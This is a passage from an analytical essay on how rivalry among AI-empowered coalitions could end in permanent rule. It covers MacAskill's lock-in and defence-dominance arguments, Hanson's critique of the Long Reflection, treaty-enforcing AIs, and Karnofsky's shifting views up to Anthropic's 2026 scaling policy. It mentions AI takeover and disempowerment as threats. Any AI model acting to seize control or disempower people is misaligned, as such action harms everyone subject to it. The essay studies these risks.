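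These are claims about what people could build, and the paper contains little about how likely they are to build it. The claims also assume that rivalry is already over, because the institution has either the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers or uncontested dominance for at least a time. So the paper does not refute Hanson. Its list of past sources of instability begins with foreign intervention, including the defeat of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Rivalry would also be most dangerous to the case in which the three have most confidence, a society that gave up technological progress, because a rival that kept advancing could easily defeat it.

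### Stability with and without a single ruler

The philosopher William MacAskill discussed the transition from rivalry to stability in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Like Karnofsky, he thought a small lead in AI could soon become decisive, and he expected one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others. He imagined Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. But a post-AGI dictator might not need to watch his citizens, because he could have them designed to support him.

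Such a regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagined a world government that is very likely to survive for 10 years, uses that time to make itself very likely to survive for another 20, and then does the same for another 40. He called this "lock-in escape velocity".

The longer periods help, but they may not be enough. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, however long the period is. A billion years takes about 27 periods, and the government has only about a 6% chance of surviving them all. If it also halves the risk from each period to the next, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%. To reach escape velocity, a regime must therefore reduce its yearly risk faster than the periods lengthen. A government without rivals would find this much easier than one that had to spend each period preparing for war.

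MacAskill also described stability without a single ruler, which would rest on defence-dominance. Under defence-dominance, holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so even a weak power can keep what it has. Past periods of defence-dominance, such as those that castles and trenches brought about, ended when attackers found new methods. A balance of power would last only if defence kept its advantage until technological maturity, when nothing new is left to invent, and still had it then.

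He thought star systems might be defensible in this way. If so, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep their position, whereas an auction would favour the richest. Even if owners later traded or gave away star systems, the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Settlement could become possible soon after an explosion in AI capabilities. MacAskill estimated that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond.

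Strong defences for space settlements might make the early years more dangerous, even though strong defences are usually reassuring because nobody gains by attacking first. If settlements will be safe once they exist, each coalition has a reason to claim as many as it can immediately, and a coalition that wants to stop another has to act before the other's spacecraft arrive. Rivalry would then lead to permanent rule by several powers, whose shares would depend on who was ahead when the spacecraft left.

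Defence-dominance might not keep those societies unchanged, since outsiders can unsettle a regime without invading it. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. To prevent this, a regime could cut off communication or use the resets Karnofsky described. Defence-dominance therefore makes permanent rule possible in each territory, but only if the ruler wants it and works to maintain it.

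MacAskill judged that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible futures range from very good to very bad, so a fall means that events have partly settled how good the future will be. It does not mean a one-in-three chance of permanent dictatorship. The same figure would result from a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, or from a certainty that it settles part. He attributed most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI, such as concentrated power and the settlement of space. The figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model, and he did not say how much of the fall he would attribute to rivalry.

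## The case for negotiation and delay, and how it changed

If a rivalry can end in permanent rule by whoever was ahead at the start, the best time to deal with it is before it begins. Negotiation and reflection, the two better transitions in Karnofsky's 2021 ranking, both depend on acting that early.

### Quotas for digital people

In the first, countries foresee the rivalry and agree on limits. Karnofsky's example in *How to make the best of the most important century?* is a quota that would let each country, or each person, create a certain number of digital people with human rights protections within a certain region of space. He added that a great many versions were possible, some much fairer than others.

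An agreement to limit the number of digital people would be hard to design. A quota per country would allow Iceland as many digital people as India. A quota per person avoids this, but digital people would be persons too, and if everyone may create ten and each of those may create ten more, the quota soon stops limiting the population. Negotiators would have to fix a total or deny digital people a right that biological people have. They would also have to limit speed, since a thousand digital people running a thousand times faster than humans can do the work of a million. And they would have to count obedient AI systems that nobody regards as people, so it might be easier to limit computing power than population. Karnofsky's later *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* raises a similar problem about elections, where a society may have to restrict either copying or voting if someone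 can copy a voter billions of times.

### The Long Reflection and Hanson's attack on it

Karnofsky thought the best transition would be one in which the world coordinated well enough to delay every irreversible step, including the start of the rivalry. The delay could allow for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the Long Reflection, a sustained period in which people decide together on their goals for the future. Karnofsky hoped they would reach the fairest available compromise between different views, and thought advanced technology might help. He wasn't sure there was any real hope of this, and noted that hardly anyone was discussing how it would work.

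Robin Hanson criticized the Long Reflection in October 2021, arguing that small local choices tend to push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thought that preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the Long Reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

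Some readers replied that the disagreement was about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a fast, hard-working economy of copied minds, and these readers thought it contained little of what people value today. Someone who doesn't mind that future, they reasoned, has little reason to make sacrifices for a period of reflection meant to avoid it. Hanson answered that he did have values, and that such a world probably contained more of what he valued than the present one does.

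This difference is real, but it doesn't weaken his practical argument. A person who would hate the world of *The Age of Em* could still agree that a pause of several centuries needs a frighteningly strong government. A better answer to his argument is to pause fewer things. People could put off unlimited copying and the settlement of space, the irreversible steps that matter most for rivalry, while ordinary life went on changing. But somebody would still have to decide which steps count as irreversible, and coalitions that expected to gain from a step would want to leave it off the list.

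### Caution and competition

Negotiation and reflection both take time. Karnofsky used the term "caution frame" for the view that the main danger lies in developing and deploying advanced AI too fast or in an adversarial way. He suggested that this view favors building trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, international meetings that aim to reduce the risk of military conflict. It also favors pushing back against hawkish foreign policy, discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and encouraging laboratories to think through the consequences before they publish their work or scale it up. He allowed that adversarial use of AI might turn out to be necessary to prevent something worse.

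The competition frame focuses on who will make the decisions. If one country develops PASTA first, its government may decide how to regulate the explosion of new technology, and perhaps whether to negotiate with anyone at all. An authoritarian government could use that position to make its rule permanent. Anyone who can tell which country or company would decide well therefore has a strong reason to help it get ahead. Karnofsky pointed out that a large enough lead can even allow for caution, because the leading country can slow down and test its systems without being overtaken.

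Karnofsky still expected people to overrate competition, because they find it more exciting to help the good side win than to prevent a disaster nobody intended, and they are too confident about which side is good. Speeding up a favoured company or country can also be lucrative. Falling behind a frightening rival is easy to fear, whereas misaligned AI sounds like science fiction and adversarial technological maturity is abstract. These are reasons to expect bias, not evidence that the competition frame is wrong. Karnofsky wrote that he put "serious weight on both frames" and did not know which was more helpful, if either was.

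Karnofsky thought the choice between caution and competition depended partly on how hard it is to prevent misalignment. People who expect this to be very hard usually favour caution, while those who expect it to be easy often favour competition, since whoever builds advanced AI first will be able to use it. But his own ranking gives a reason for caution even if preventing misalignment is easy, because rivalry between the owners of obedient AI would still be dangerous.

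### From rivalry to power imbalances

Karnofsky surveyed the dangers again in early 2023, in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, but dropped the term "adversarial technological maturity". The nearest equivalent was "power imbalances". In 2021 he had mainly described coalitions racing or attacking each other. Now he stressed the power that a short lead could give one coalition, and compared this to how a few smallish European states took over much of the world.

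In 2021, rivalry was one of Karnofsky's two main reasons for caution. In 2023, he instead presented caution as the response to misaligned AI and competition as the response to power imbalances, so the question about power became mostly about who should lead. He still suggested slowing down, writing that each company and government had an incentive to hurry and that a coordinated agreement could help all of them move more slowly.

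Karnofsky also raised the idea of deals made in advance, in which two equally matched parties would agree to share resources and territory instead of competing for everything. He said he didn't know whether anyone could enforce such a deal, and that he had seen little work on the question.

Karnofsky's first priority was misaligned AI, because he thought that it was likely by default, that wider understanding of the risk would help prevent it, and that people underrated it compared with the hope that their own side would win. He was nervous about trying to help the United States win because he expected American policymakers to neglect caution. He also feared that a nationalised project would provoke other countries into starting their own, and that some of those countries might raise public money faster.

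A later proposal for delay has similar priorities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for countries to delay building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely. It lists extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of AI, but argues that humanity could probably survive them and that AI able to disempower people permanently is a greater threat. But survival is a low standard for judging the outcome Karnofsky feared in 2021, since people could survive under a permanent tyranny.

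### Making a deal hold

The sharing deal is hard to enforce because the balance of power may change after the parties sign it. A year after they sign as equals, one may be centuries ahead in technology, and the other could no longer punish it for keeping everything. Both can foresee this, so neither has much reason to slow down in return for a promise to share.

MacAskill suggested a possible solution in the Forethought essay that also discusses permanent rule. Two countries could write a treaty and train an AI to understand and enforce it. Both would build their military and police AIs to obey the treaty and to stop anyone from making AIs that did not. Stored copies of the original treaty AI would guard against drift, as they would for a single institution's AI. A country that pulled ahead would then have no army that would break the treaty.

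Each side would have to verify what the other's AI systems were loyal to. MacAskill thought this possible in principle, if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. But inspectors would also need to know that no systems were hidden, and each country would have to open its most secret military software to a rival. By the time the explosion in research produced the inspection methods, it might also have given one side a decisive lead.

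If the treaty were enforceable, both sides could have good reason to sign it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argued that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous prize is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. The average share is the same either way, so the argument depends on the first part of the prize being worth more than the last. A ruler who valued every additional star system equally would be indifferent between the two options, unless a fight would also destroy some of the star systems.

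Mistakes in a treaty of this kind could last forever. MacAskill therefore recommended explicitly temporary commitments, which lapse unless renewed. He cited Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after 19 years. He also cited Intelsat, a multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. MacAskill thought the temporary start had helped bring in countries other than the United States.

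He suggested that a treaty might measure its term in computation instead of calendar years. For digital people running a thousand times faster than humans, Jefferson's 19 years would feel like 19,000. But if one side expects to be much stronger when a treaty expires, it can wait, and the other side has a reason to act before then. A temporary treaty therefore has to keep the parties roughly equal while it lasts.

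### Growth without war

A treaty against attack would not be enough, because a country might win without attacking anyone. MacAskill worried that a country, or even a company, with a temporary lead in technology could seize resources in the solar system and then outgrow everyone else. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured 1% of it would have about ten million times as much energy as the Earth receives. Rivals who wanted to stop the expansion might have to strike first.

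He thought it reasonably likely that, by default, whoever seized such resources first would keep them. To prevent this, governments could ban certain uses of space resources or require multilateral approval for them. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Karnofsky's limit on regions of space is a similar rule.

Few governments take large-scale space settlement seriously, so MacAskill suggested rules that would take effect only later, for example when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such a rule might be easy to agree on now because it wouldn't restrict anyone yet, but it could leave very little time once it took effect. An economy at 1% of the Earth's needs fewer than seven doublings to match it, which would take less than seven months if it doubled every month. Well before the rule took effect, the parties would need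 to agree on what it required and how to enforce it.

### Whether the racers want to stop

MacAskill also hoped that countries might agree to slow the growth of AI itself. He described their situation as an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Cooperation becomes easier when the situation repeats and each side can detect cheating and respond in the next round. He thought the leaders of both the United States and China would want to avoid an economy that doubled every six months, because people at the top have the most to lose from upheaval. One country could pledge to build only so many power stations a year, and the other could follow. This works only if a country cannot win by cheating once, and MacAskill acknowledged that very fast progress could tempt one to try.

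Karnofsky rejected the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the current race between AI developers. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that many developers do not wish they could slow down, because some don't believe in the risks and others may not care. He said that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and could recruit more easily. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly. He compared the situation to being hunted by tigers, since a person who fights back has not betrayed an agreement with them.

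Karnofsky has a personal interest in this conclusion, which supports staying in the race. He works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and co-founder and holds a lot of equity. He called concern about this legitimate and told listeners to judge his arguments instead of trusting him.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the coordination picture might have been more accurate when a few relatively worried companies led the field. Karnofsky partly agreed but thought a slowdown would have been less valuable then because people would have done little with the extra time. Wiblin also suggested that some leaders might be privately worried. Karnofsky replied that, from what he knew of the main players, very little would change if they all said what they thought.

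This is consistent with Karnofsky's 2021 description of rivalry after advanced AI exists, since coalitions that want to race would produce that rivalry at least as readily as reluctant ones. But it weakens his hopes of preventing the rivalry. Meetings that build trust are most useful between parties who would both slow down if they could rely on each other, and they do less for a party that sees no danger. Unlike actors who want only growth, such a party may be mistaken about the facts, so it might still change its mind. A government that dismisses the risk of misaligned AI could well take the threat of a rival's permanent victory seriously.

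Karnofsky still saw a role for common rules. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development, and that getting the risk really low would require government policy that bound everyone. He considered an American lead a legitimate goal, partly because a deal might be easier from a position of strength. If two countries are nearly level, either might win by breaking the agreement. But he did not want the leader to use its advantage to take over the world. He suggested that a better aim might be to get through the transition without big changes in today's balance of power, which countries might find easier to agree on than a victory for the good side.

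Karnofsky had also become more worried about human rulers. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much, and would probably be worse because humans are more likely to be vindictive. In 2021 he had ranked misaligned AI as worse than human-controlled futures, with some exceptions.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Karnofsky defended a revision he had led of Anthropic's policy for managing the risks of its models. The new version dropped what many people had read as a promise to pause alone if the company could not keep risks low. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company argued that if it slowed down and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. This resembles Karnofsky's 2021 worry that less careful parties would outnumber the rest, but here it is a reason for the careful party to keep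 going.

Karnofsky added that if one company paused alone, the pause would probably fail as a warning. He expected a long period in which a company could neither show that its systems were safe nor convince the public that they were dangerous, and he thought a pause then would look like a false alarm. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he said that other companies' attitudes could change. In 2023, however, he had suggested that companies might deserve more trust if they showed they were willing to risk their own lead to make everyone safer. A company that no longer promises to pause alone gives outsiders less evidence of that willingness.
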